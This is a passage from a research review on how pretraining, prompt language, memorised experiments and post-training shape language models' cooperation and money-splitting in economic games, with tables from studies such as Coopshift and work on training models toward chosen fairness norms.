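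OLMo 3 and Qwen3 respond to the payoffs. OLMo 3, for example, volunteers 83% of the time when volunteering is cheap and 30% when it is expensive. Both models often volunteer but rarely contribute to the fund. This makes sense for a player who cares about money, because volunteering pays when nobody else does it, while contributing always costs the contributor more than they get back.

The ranking of the base models also changes after post-training. DeepSeekMath, for example, contributes 99% of the time as a base model and about 4% of the time after post-training. Liu and colleagues therefore show that base models differ in how they answer, but provide little evidence that pretraining determines how the families rank.

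### Prompt language and the developer's country

Fairness norms differ between human societies, and so does the text those societies produce. If a model absorbs the norms in its training text, it might divide money differently when prompted in another language. A model trained mainly on Chinese text might also divide money differently from other models. The effect of prompt language is easier to test, because the same model can answer in each language, which keeps post-training constant.

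*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compares English and Vietnamese prompts in a ten-round public goods game with three models, including Claude and Mistral. Cooperation began at about 40% to 60% in both languages, but often fell faster and further in Vietnamese. The paper suggests that English prompts may evoke more of what the models learned about fairness and reciprocity. This is a conjecture, and the models may instead understand Vietnamese less well.

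The language of the prompt can also affect how models play the ultimatum game. In one version of the prompts in *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), the second player's payoffs differed reliably across English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, with Gujarati differing from both English and Hindi. The first player's payoffs did not differ reliably. Even a reliable difference would be hard to trace to any one norm, because all four languages are widely spoken in India and the text in each may reflect a mixture of local norms.

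Translation can also change the task by accident. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), models responded to changes in the size of the stakes about twice as strongly in some languages as in others. But only the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward, so the researchers do not treat the differences as evidence of culture. Several independent translations of each prompt would help separate the effect of a language from the effect of one translator's wording.

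The developer's country is only a rough guide to the training text, because Chinese developers also use a lot of English text. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries on two surveys of values. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Writing the prompts in Chinese, or telling the models to answer as a Chinese person, changed this only slightly. Shared English text could explain the result, but so could similar post-training.

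Models from the same country can also play games quite differently. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked one model from each of four Chinese developers to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One outside model turned all the strategies into programs, so that differences in coding skill would not distort the comparison. The programs then competed in simulated populations where successful strategies spread.

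Aggressive strategies took over in 1% of simulations with Qwen3-Max's strategies and 9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The average for the four Chinese models was 5%, the same as for Western models in earlier work. That work used a different method to turn strategies into programs, so the match between the averages is less certain than the gap between the Chinese developers. All the prompts were in English. The models had already been post-trained, so the gap could come from post-training.

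The effects of post-training do not divide by country either. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines how models weigh a person's preferences against the norms of that person's culture. Instruction tuning moved Llama and Qwen toward personal preferences, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward cultural norms.

Base models, which have no post-training to complicate the comparison, show no clear national pattern. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game, the three Chinese base models contributed 17%, 37% and 99% of the time at the higher return, while the three American ones contributed 20%, 98.5% and nearly 100%. With so few models, only a very large national difference would be visible. Still, nothing in this evidence suggests that a developer's country usefully predicts how its models divide money.

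### Memorised experiments

A model that offers half may be repeating a result from a published experiment. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that language models are often less like a game theory student who has memorised the solution to the prisoner's dilemma than one who understands what an equilibrium is and can find one in an unfamiliar game.

If models only repeat answers from their pretraining data, pretraining could still be the source of the differences between families. But repetition would limit what we could learn from the games. A model that has only memorised the usual answer to the ultimatum game may behave quite differently when it negotiates the price of a used car.

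One way to detect memorisation is to change the rules of a standard game. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on such altered games. The model performed correctly under different settings in five of them, but in a public goods game it kept contributing similar amounts even when contributions earned no return. This could be a memorised answer or a habit of cooperating regardless of the payoffs.

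Researchers can also test whether a model recognises the game. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that when groups of models appear to develop shared conventions on their own, behaviour alone cannot show whether they did so or recalled training data. Its checks include whether a model identifies the task as a coordination game and predicts that the players will converge on one answer.

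Models seem to contain a good deal of information about the experimental results. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people split the money equally when a dictator can also take money from the other player. It did so for studies published before its training data ended, so it may have learned the results directly. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports that base models are also good at predicting human choices in bargaining over several rounds, and better than their post-trained versions.

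But a model can learn how people play these games without playing the same way. Reports of the games are easy to find online, so every major family has probably learned from them. If models mainly repeated the human results, they would all offer close to half, but Araujo and Uhlig's six models did not. Repeating a textbook could explain the lowest offers, but neither source explains the small Llama model's average of 68%.

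*Social Priors* also provides evidence against simple repetition. Its documents described people using chatbots for everyday tasks, not economic games, but the motive given for those people's behavior changed how much the models sent in a trust game. The prosocial and antisocial models started from the same Qwen model, so they had been trained on the same published experiments.

A stronger test would compare the offers of two base models, one trained with reports of dictator and ultimatum games and one trained without them. The difference would show how much a model's offers depend on those reports. Tice and colleagues used a list of blocked terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of their pretraining documents. Reports of the games must make up a far smaller share, so filtering them out should require replacing fewer documents.

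## What post-training changes

Comparing successive versions of the same model is the easiest way to isolate the effect of post-training. *Coopshift* covers seven base models and two later versions of each.

The first of these versions had supervised fine-tuning, and the second was then trained further on preferences or rewards. Four lineages used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Two used RLHF, and DeepSeekMath used reinforcement learning on maths problems. In three lineages, one organisation post-trained another's base model: Nvidia built Nemotron on Alibaba's Qwen3, Hugging Face built Zephyr on Mistral, and the Allen Institute built Tülu on Llama 3.1.

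### Cooperation in seven lineages

Liu and colleagues had copies of each version play seven games with each other, again for 200 rounds. They told each copy that there was a 99% chance of another round and that it should aim for long-run points. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in five of the games, averaged across the seven lineages. These results are for the payoffs that most favoured cooperation, with up to 40 past rounds visible to each copy.

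| Game | Cooperative choice | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to a shared fund | 59.8 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| Shared resource | Take less from a common stock | 68.0 | 31.4 | 23.6 |
| Donation | Pay a cost so that the others gain | 54.3 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for a benefit that everyone gets | 80.6 | 51.9 | 46.0 |
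| Assurance | Join a project that pays only if enough others join | 87.2 | 80.8 | 85.2 |

Post-trained models also cooperated less in the trust game. They cooperated more only in the traveler's dilemma, where a high claim is the cooperative choice. Average claims rose from 40 out of 100 for base models to 67 after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 63.

The averages hide large differences between lineages. In the public goods game, contributions fell in four lineages and rose in three:

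| Lineage | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 99.8% | 40.7% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeekMath | 98.6% | 35.6% | 3.8% |
| Tülu (from Llama) | 98.5% | 50.6% | 45.4% |
| Zephyr (from Mistral) | 47.9% | 56.8% | 90.6% |
| InternLM2 | 36.9% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| OLMo 3 | 20.3% | 8.5% | 16.1% |
| Nemotron (from Qwen3) | 16.8% | 63.9% | 50.7% |

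Three base models contributed almost every time, whatever the return, which may reflect a tendency to choose one label. The drop in contribution rates in these three lineages accounts for the whole decline in the overall average. In the other four lineages, the average contribution rate rose from 30% to 44% and then to 53%.

The decline in the other games depends less on those three lineages. Without them, restraint in the shared resource game still fell from 47% to 29%, and donations fell from 23% to 16%. Post-training therefore seems to reduce some kinds of cooperation, but by much less than the averages across all seven lineages.

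Post-training also made models respond more to the payoffs. When the return on a contribution fell from 0.8 to 0.4, base models contributed 3 percentage points less on average, while fully post-trained models contributed 11 points less. The base model behind Tülu contributed about 98% of the time at both returns, but Tülu's rate dropped from 45% to 18%. Some of the apparent loss of generosity may therefore reflect a better understanding of the game.

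#### Longer histories

Liu and colleagues ran every game twice, once showing players at most the last two rounds and once showing up to 40. They call it the "memory curse" when players cooperate less with the longer history. Across the six games where players choose between two actions, cooperation fell with the longer history by 1 point for base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 points after the final stage.

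The fully post-trained models declined by 10 points more than the base models, and supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 7 of those points. The last stage's contribution is small enough to be chance. In one lineage, InternLM2, the base model declined more than its post-trained versions, losing nearly 8 points with the longer history while they lost fewer than 3.

A possible explanation is that post-trained models stop cooperating when a partner defects and are slow to resume, which gives the partner a reason to stop too. With a longer history, the models would still see old defections.

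A separate test that gave different versions the same past records offers some support. The prompt described a public goods game and said this was the last round. Withholding earns more in a last round whatever happened before, so a player who cares only about points should ignore the record. Yet showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 12 points after the final stage. The effect varied greatly between lineages, and the prompts with records were longer, which could also have affected the answers.

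### Why cooperation is not a rule for dividing money

A model's contribution rate is weak evidence of how it would split $100. Suppose three players each hold one unit, and every unit contributed returns 0.8 units to each player. If all three contribute, each ends with 2.4 units. If nobody does, each keeps 1. Both outcomes give every player the same amount, so a group that cares only about equality has no reason to prefer either.

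The Fehr-Schmidt formula shows how a dislike of inequality could still affect contributions. With three players, the formula averages the penalty over the other two. If those two both contribute, a player who withholds ends with 2.6 while they get 1.6 each. Withholding earns the player 0.2 more than contributing would, but puts the player one unit ahead. The player therefore contributes only if b, the weight on being ahead, exceeds 0.2. At a return of 0.4, withholding earns an extra 0.6, so b must exceed 0.6. The average b in people, 0.331, is high enough in the first case but not in the second.

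If the other two players withhold, a player who contributes ends with 0.8 while they each have 1.8. The contributor loses 0.2 and falls behind the others, so nobody who follows the formula would contribute.

The same attitude to inequality can therefore produce full cooperation in one group and none in another. This makes the results of *Coopshift*'s repeated games harder to interpret, because all the players in a group are copies of the same version, so changing the version changes both the player and its partners. Lower cooperation after post-training could mean weaker concern for others, or the same concern with less trust that others will contribute.

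None of the seven games lets a player choose how to divide a fixed sum. The trust game comes closest, because each of two trustees decides whether to return part of what an investment has earned. In one version, a trustee holding 15 units can return either 7 or nothing, so a trustee willing to return 3 has no way to show it.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

If training on problems with checkable answers teaches a model to look for the most profitable move, the model should cooperate less wherever cooperating costs money. DeepSeekMath fits this prediction. After reinforcement learning on maths problems, its contributions to the public fund fell from 36% to 4%, and when volunteering cost little, its volunteering rate fell from 46% to 17%. In the assurance game, where joining is profitable as long as enough others join, cooperation stayed at about 87% under the best terms.

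Nemotron does not fit this pattern. Liu and colleagues followed it through seven training stages and measured its average cooperation in six games, both in single decisions and in 200-round games where it could see up to 40 past rounds.

| Latest training stage | Single decisions | Repeated games |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58% | 54% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39% | 46% |
| RLHF | 51% | 39% |
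| Following instructions | 66% | 56% |
| Maths | 63% | 57% |
| Programming | 60% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 60% | 54% |

Three rounds of training on maths and code changed cooperation only slightly. The largest increase came from the stage that rewarded following explicit instructions about how to format an answer, which has no obvious connection to cooperation. After that stage, the model's choices in repeated games also depended much less on the payoffs. The increase may therefore reflect a stronger default towards cooperating rather than more concern for the other players.

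All the versions in this comparison wrote a rationale before choosing, so the comparison isolates the effect of training from the effect of reasoning before a choice. Such reasoning can change a model's behavior without any new training. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated 58% less often when it had to reconsider its first answer. Reasoning training could therefore lower giving simply by making a model reason every time it answers, which would fit their finding that reasoning models give less in dictator games.

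However, reasoning models are not less cooperative with every partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, they cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with partners who tried to exploit them, a larger difference than models without reasoning showed. A model that adjusts to its partner this way could do well in a repeated negotiation.

Withdrawing cooperation can also leave everyone worse off. *Corrupted by Reasoning* used a public goods game in which players could choose to join a group that punished free-riders. Reasoning models contributed less than ordinary models and earned less in total. They calculated each player's advantage but still joined the punishing group less often, though it would have paid them more.

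### What people endorse and what they do

Preference training rewards answers that raters approve of, and people often approve of behaviour they don't practise. Someone may say that a negotiator should stay calm and reasonable, then turn down a good offer because the last one was insulting. Post-training could therefore teach a model how people think they should behave and weaken what it learned in pretraining about how they actually behave.

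Shapira and colleagues tested this with 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round. The model read the record up to the point where a person had to accept or reject an offer. The researchers then compared the probabilities it assigned to the words "accept" and "reject" with what the person did.

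They counted a win for whichever version's probabilities correlated better with people's choices, and left out pairs in which neither version predicted well. They also tested the models on one-shot games and on choices between lotteries.

| Choices to predict | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum | 75 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller | 32 | 4 |
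| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won nearly ten to one in the games with several rounds but lost in the other two settings. Within the bargaining game, post-trained models likewise won 61 to 32 on first-round decisions, while base models won 82 to 4 on later ones. Prompt format does not explain this, because base models still won about five to one when both versions received identical text. A general loss of ability does not explain it either, because post-trained models would then have done worse everywhere.

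Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a normative bias, shifting their predictions toward the behaviour people endorse. In a single decision, people often behave in roughly that way. Over several rounds, they also bluff, hold grudges and return favours, and base models seem to retain more of this behaviour.

#### How preference training narrows behaviour

The researchers link the bias to a standard result about RLHF. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer x is proportional to

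(old probability of x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the reward for the answer and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model.

As a hypothetical example of how this could change a fairness norm, suppose a base model proposes an equal split 40% of the time and a low offer 60% of the time. If raters favour the equal split by a margin of 2β, training multiplies its weight by e² (about 7.4), from 0.4 to 2.96. The low offer's weight stays at 0.6, so the trained model proposes an equal split 83% of the time. With a margin of 4β, it does so 97% of the time.

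If another base model starts at 10%, the same two margins take it to 45% and 86%. Moderate training on identical preferences can therefore leave two families far apart because their base models behaved differently, while stronger training brings them together. In this ideal case, preference training can't create a behaviour that the base model never shows.

#### Two meanings of "normative"

Shapira and colleagues describe the endorsed behaviour as fair and cooperative, but they did not measure what raters endorse, which weakens the evidence for a normative bias where fairness is concerned. They show instead that post-trained models' predictions in one-shot games correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, than base models' predictions did (0.41 versus 0.28 on average).

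The equilibrium is often not what people would call fair. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players defect, and in the ultimatum game, the proposer offers a cent. Shifts toward textbook answers and toward approved behaviour would therefore have opposite effects on a model's offers. We can't tell from these results which shift post-training produces when a model divides money.

A model's predictions about people can also differ from its own play. *Coopshift* shows that, on average, a record of past defections affects a model's choices more after post-training, which is the opposite of what we would expect if post-training weakened its tendency to retaliate. A post-trained model may respond to bad treatment itself while predicting that people will be more forgiving.

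#### A broader test of human behaviour

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested predictions on a far wider range of tasks. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. The researchers compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families by how much probability each model assigned to the participants' responses.

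Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison. Instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow requests, worsened predictions by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and reasoning training worsened them by 0.14. Both effects are small by the usual conventions in psychology. Among Qwen models, the effect of instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the newer base models predicted people better.

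Binz and colleagues found some loss from post-training in every area they tested, whereas in the other study post-trained models did better than base models on lotteries and one-shot games. The format may explain the difference. Each Psych-201 record covers a participant's whole session, so the model usually sees many of that person's earlier answers. The later rounds of a bargaining game are similar, and base models did better there too.

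Whether post-training makes a model better or worse at predicting human behaviour depends on what the training rewards. Centaur, a model that researchers fine-tuned on participants' answers, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

### How post-training can separate families

*Whose Norms?* found that instruction tuning moved models in different directions, which suggests that post-training does not affect every model the same way. If it did, it could not explain why families differ unless their base models already differed. In one scenario, a guest at a dinner in India could either wait for the host, as is customary, or start eating while the food was hot, as the guest preferred.

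Llama moved furthest toward personal preference, while Qwen moved only slightly. Mistral moved furthest toward custom, and the finished model chose custom almost every time. The researchers note that Meta describes Llama's training as aimed at helpfulness and safety, while Mistral mainly describes its model as following instructions. This is only a correlation between a few short descriptions and a few results. Choosing between custom and preference is also a different task from dividing money, so a model that follows custom could be generous or stingy.

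The lineages in *Coopshift* moved apart in a similar way. In the public goods game, differences between lineages account for 91% of the variation in how supervised fine-tuning changed contributions, and differences between payoff settings account for the rest. The more cooperative base models did not generally become the more cooperative final models. The rank correlation between base and final contributions is about −0.36, though this estimate is very imprecise because there are only seven lineages.

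These results make post-training a plausible source of family differences, but each family combines its own base model with its own training recipe. The same recipe might have opposite effects on two base models, particularly if one already strongly favors a certain label. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept different preferences even after training on the same data. An equivalent experiment on fairness would apply each of several post-training recipes to each of several base models, then have the resulting models divide money.

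### Whether human feedback makes models too generous

Araujo and Uhlig suspected that training for politeness had led some models to offer more than half, but they did not test base models. The overall decline in cooperation after post-training seems to contradict this explanation, though both could be true because the evidence comes from different tasks.

#### The game

A model can be generous in one game and not in another. Under the most favorable terms in each game, Zephyr's final version contributed 91% of the time in the public goods game but paid to help others only 19% of the time in the donation game. Contributors get back 0.8 of each unit they give, while donors get nothing back directly. Giving away more than half of a sum looks more like donating than contributing. Donations fell between the base model and the final version in six of the seven lineages, which counts against the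 idea that post-training makes models generous in general.

The other player can reject an ultimatum offer but not a donation. Araujo and Uhlig later attributed the offers above half to the risk of rejection. If post-training made a model more cautious about rejection, its offers could rise even as its donations fell.

#### Repetition

Each ultimatum offer in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment was a single decision with no history, while the decline in *Coopshift*'s table comes from long repeated games. The last stage of training had a different effect in single decisions. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, from the supervised version to the final one.

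| Game | Change in single decisions | Change in repeated games |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 |
| Shared resource | +3.5 | −7.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 |

Preference training may therefore make a model more giving in a single choice without making it more cooperative in a long relationship. This partly supports the politeness conjecture, although the changes vary widely between lineages and the donation game again shows the opposite pattern. The increase can also still leave a model below its starting point. Nemotron's cooperation in single decisions fell from 58% to 39% with supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF raised it only to 51%.

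#### Model size

Size does not easily explain the conflict. The lineages in *Coopshift* have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the two models with the highest average offers in the ultimatum game have 3 and 7 billion. Some of the models are also closely related. Zephyr comes from a Mistral base model of the same size as the Mistral assistant that offered 62%, and Tülu comes from the Llama generation that Meta cut down to make the model that offered 68%. In the public goods game, post-training raised contributions in the Mistral lineage and lowered them in the Llama lineage. However, Mistral and Meta post-trained the assistants that made the offers themselves, so this comparison cannot rule out an effect of feedback on either assistant.

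Larger models might still respond differently. The only evidence on this concerns how well models predict human choices, where post-training had a larger effect on larger models. In Shapira and colleagues' bargaining game, base and post-trained models' correlations with human choices typically differed by 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and by 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The models were all open-weight, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their main models.

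A direct test would be fairly easy, because all 21 model versions in *Coopshift* are available to download. A researcher could have each one play the dictator and ultimatum games. If human feedback makes models more generous, offers should rise in both games after preference training. If it makes them more cautious about refusal, offers should rise only in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse. If offers above half already appear in the base models, feedback is not their original source.

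### How people judge an AI that divides money

Human feedback can teach a fairness norm only if raters favour some divisions of money over others. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) measured such judgments in two experiments with 2,658 people. In the first, 1,153 people in the UK rated every whole-pound division of £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person had made the division, and the rest read that the person had left it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm rather than their own opinion.

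Both groups rated the equal split the most appropriate. But they rated eight of the eleven divisions lower when a language model made them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the differences were:

| Given to the other player | Change in rating when a model decides |
|---|---|
| £0 | −0.10 |
| £2 | −0.17 |
| £4 | −0.21 |
| £5 | −0.20 |
| £6 | −0.12 |
| £8 | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| £10 | +0.07 (could be chance) |

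On average, people judged divisions that favoured the divider more harshly. If raters apply the same standard when they compare a model's answers, they could push models away from selfish offers. This might help explain why many assistants divide money nearly equally, but no one seems to have tested it.

The details complicate this explanation. People's extra harshness toward a model lowered its rating for an equal split almost as much as for a £4 offer, so it gives the model little additional reason to choose £5 over £4. The penalty shrinks for offers above half, and for gifts of £8 or more the difference could be chance. Raters who felt this way would judge a very generous model about the same as a very generous person, but would still prefer an equal split.

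In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to refuse each offer in an ultimatum game. They considered it more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half when it came from a language model than when it came from a person. For low offers, the source made no reliable difference. People may be suspicious of a model that gives away too much, in which case raters in post-training would have little reason to reward offers like Llama 3.2's 68%.

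People objected no more to a language model refusing an offer on someone's behalf than to a person refusing it. Raters with this attitude would not discourage a model from setting a high minimum acceptable offer.

Rating a division of £10 also differs from giving human feedback, where raters usually compare whole answers to ordinary requests. Few of those requests involve splitting money, and other models now supply many of the ratings. A researcher could test whether raters pass on a preference for equality by giving a reward model pairs of answers that differ only in the proposed split. Repeating the test with the divider described as a person would show whether the reward model's scores, like the participants' ratings, differ for the same split when an AI proposes it.

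## Training a model toward a chosen fairness norm

Raters may pass a fairness norm on to a model without meaning to, but a developer could pick a norm and train the model to follow it. If that works reliably, some of the differences between model families could reflect the norms their developers chose.

### Choices generated from a formula

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tried to give OpenAI's GPT-4o two characters, one purely self-interested and one moral. The moral character was based on an idea that economists borrow from Kant, which is to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

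They wrote each character as a utility function. Let x be the agent's strategy, y the strategy it expects the other player to use, and E(x, y) the agent's expected earnings.

Self-interested: U = E(x, y)

Moral: U = (1 − k)·E(x, y) + k·E(x, x)

The last term, E(x, x), is what the agent would earn if the other player used the same strategy. Lu and colleagues set k to 0.5, which gives this hypothetical payoff the same weight as the expected payoff. Unlike the Fehr-Schmidt formula, neither function penalizes inequality.

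All the training examples came from one game, a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player 34. The agent is equally likely to move first or second. It expects other players to behave like the people in an earlier experiment, who cooperated 33% of the time as first movers, 28% in reply to cooperation and 11% in reply to defection.

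The two formulas recommend different strategies here:

| Strategy | Points expected against people | Points expected against a copy | Moral utility (average of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |
| Cooperate when first, defect when second | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate when first, return cooperation when second | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |

The self-interested agent looks only at the first column of points, so it cooperates when it moves first and defects when it moves second. The moral agent also cooperates when it moves second if the other player has cooperated, because two copies that both cooperate earn 81 each.

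Lu and colleagues generated 400 examples like this for each character, all with different payoffs. Each contained the rules, a worked calculation and the best strategy. For 80% of the examples, they chose payoffs at which the intended character would act differently from other types, such as an altruist or someone averse to inequality. They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on each set.

#### Games outside the training set

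The researchers tested both copies on the prisoner's dilemma and on two games that were not in the training examples. These two games offered only two options at each step. In the ultimatum game, for example, the proposer chose between an equal split of 100 points and one fixed unequal split. Each percentage is an average over six sets of payoffs.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested version | Moral version |
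|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

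In the game it was trained on, the self-interested version stopped returning cooperation altogether. The moral version mostly kept returning it. It always did so when mutual cooperation paid 55 points or more, but only 32% of the time when mutual cooperation paid 45, a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator got 10. That one exception fits its formula well, because two copies would earn more on average if one exploited the other (50 points) than if both cooperated (45).

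The training carried over much less well to the other games. A self-interested player in the trust game should never return money, but this version did so more than half the time. It also returned money more often when keeping it paid 90 points (77%) than when keeping it paid 80 (33%), although the higher payoff gives a selfish player more reason to keep it.

The ultimatum game is the closest to the question of family differences, and there the training hardly changed the offers at all. GPT-4o already proposed the equal split 96% of the time, and both trained versions always did. What changed was how often they refused. Refusing leaves each player with 10 points, so a responder who accepts earns more in every row of this table:

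| Points offered to the responder | People accept | GPT-4o accepts | Self-interested version accepts | Moral version accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 35 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| 25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Neither formula ever calls for a refusal here, but the self-interested version acts as if its minimum acceptable offer were nearly 30%, which is stricter than most of the people. Anyone who saw only these refusals would probably guess that its developer had trained it to insist on fairness.

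The self-interested version's equal offers are easier to reconcile with selfishness, because it predicted that other players would accept an unequal split only 41% of the time on average. At a split of 80 to 20 it predicted 32%, which makes the unequal offer worth about 32 points to the proposer, compared with a certain 50 for the equal one. People actually accepted that split 88% of the time, so proposing it to them would have earned about 72 points. Lu and colleagues had expected a Kantian proposer to offer the unequal split and accept any offer, but the moral version did neither consistently.

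The researchers also fitted each version's choices with a formula that combines both kinds of motive. The weight on being ahead, called b in the Fehr-Schmidt formula, fell from 0.61 before training to 0.22 in the self-interested version and 0.44 in the moral one, though the training examples implied a b of zero for both. The Kantian weight k rose from 0.05 to 0.41 in the moral version, close to the intended 0.5, but it also rose to 0.17 in the self-interested version, where the target was zero. Lu and colleagues treat these numbers as summaries of behaviour and do not claim that the model contains such preferences.

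Some of the errors may come from the small training set. The self-interested version always cooperated as a first mover, even when its own predictions about the other player implied that defecting would be more profitable. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because they included many examples in which cooperating first was the best move. The model may have learned to cooperate first by default, along with or instead of learning to calculate the best move.

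Even so, the two versions behaved differently when they set prices as one of two competing sellers, a task very different from the training games. Under prompts that stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price, the moral version charged well below it, and untrained GPT-4o charged somewhat above it. Under prompts that encouraged collusion, all three charged above the competitive price, but the moral version charged the least and GPT-4o the most. Lower prices leave more of the surplus with the buyers, so in this setting the training changed how the gains were divided.

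A selfish pattern can also appear without this kind of training. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models built mainly for science and coding. Both models showed almost no cooperation except as responders in the ultimatum game, where they accepted unequal offers. So a low offer from a model is poor evidence that its developer wanted low offers.

### Lessons in economics

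Another way to teach a model to be strategic is to train it on economics problems with right answers. For *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,100 of these in fifteen categories, including behavioural biases, logic and game theory. They used 1,800 for training and 300 for testing. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned, a smaller relative of the DeepSeek model in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment.

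The training had two steps. The model first learned from 868 worked solutions that a stronger model had written, all with correct final answers. It then practised on the problems by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the algorithm generates several answers, scores them, and compares each score with the average of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

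In a simplified example, one of four answers is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right one more probable. The scores depend only on the answer's format and correctness, not on generosity.

Zhou and colleagues report that the trained model played more rationally in games against other agents, even though it had never practised with another player. The training did transfer, but its problems were not very different from the games. For example, 250 of the training questions concerned enforceability in repeated games, so the training covered much of the relevant theory.

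It is also unclear how this training would affect a fairness norm. In one set of ten games, the researchers had the model play against itself and counted how often the result was a Nash equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, every possible division can be a Nash equilibrium. If a responder will refuse anything below half, for instance, the proposer's best offer is half, and the responder's best reply is to accept it. A model could therefore reach equilibrium more often without becoming less generous. In the other set of games, the researchers measured how often the model beat a fixed opponent, which reflects competitive skill and is also little evidence of how the model would divide $100.

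If economics lessons lower a model's offers, the effect should show up in a dictator game, where only one answer is selfish. A shorter lesson may have lowered the offers of the villagers in northeast India.

### Learning from human judgments

A developer could train a model on what people consider fair instead of choosing a formula. Han and colleagues tried this with Phi-4 and Gemma 3, using people's judgments of their own shares of a pirate treasure. They trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged.

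The gains were uneven and came mostly from the models giving the most common human answer to each question. People often disagreed, and the models did not learn how much. Han and colleagues conclude that the existing data are too small to teach a model the full range of human judgments. The 372 different questions had only about four human answers each, so it would be hard for a model to learn that, say, 70% of people would accept a share.

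The way researchers measure agreement may add to the problem, because scoring a model by how often it agrees with individuals can penalize it for matching the group's mix of answers. Suppose three quarters of people find a share acceptable. A model that always answers yes will agree with a randomly chosen person 75% of the time. A model that answers yes 75% of the time, as people do, will agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

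In their main comparison, Han and colleagues also had the open-weight models always give their most probable answer. A model that had learned the right proportions would then give the same answers as one that had learned only the majority view. The probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" would be more informative.

More data might help, as Centaur's success at predicting people suggests. But a model that always follows the majority may be good enough for a developer, or even preferable. Two developers who trained on judgments from different populations could then produce sharply different models, even if those judgments overlapped a great deal. If 55% of people in one country and 45% in another would accept a certain share, a model trained on the first group would always accept it and a model trained on the second would always refuse.

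### What developers have written down

Some developers publish the principles they want their models to follow. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

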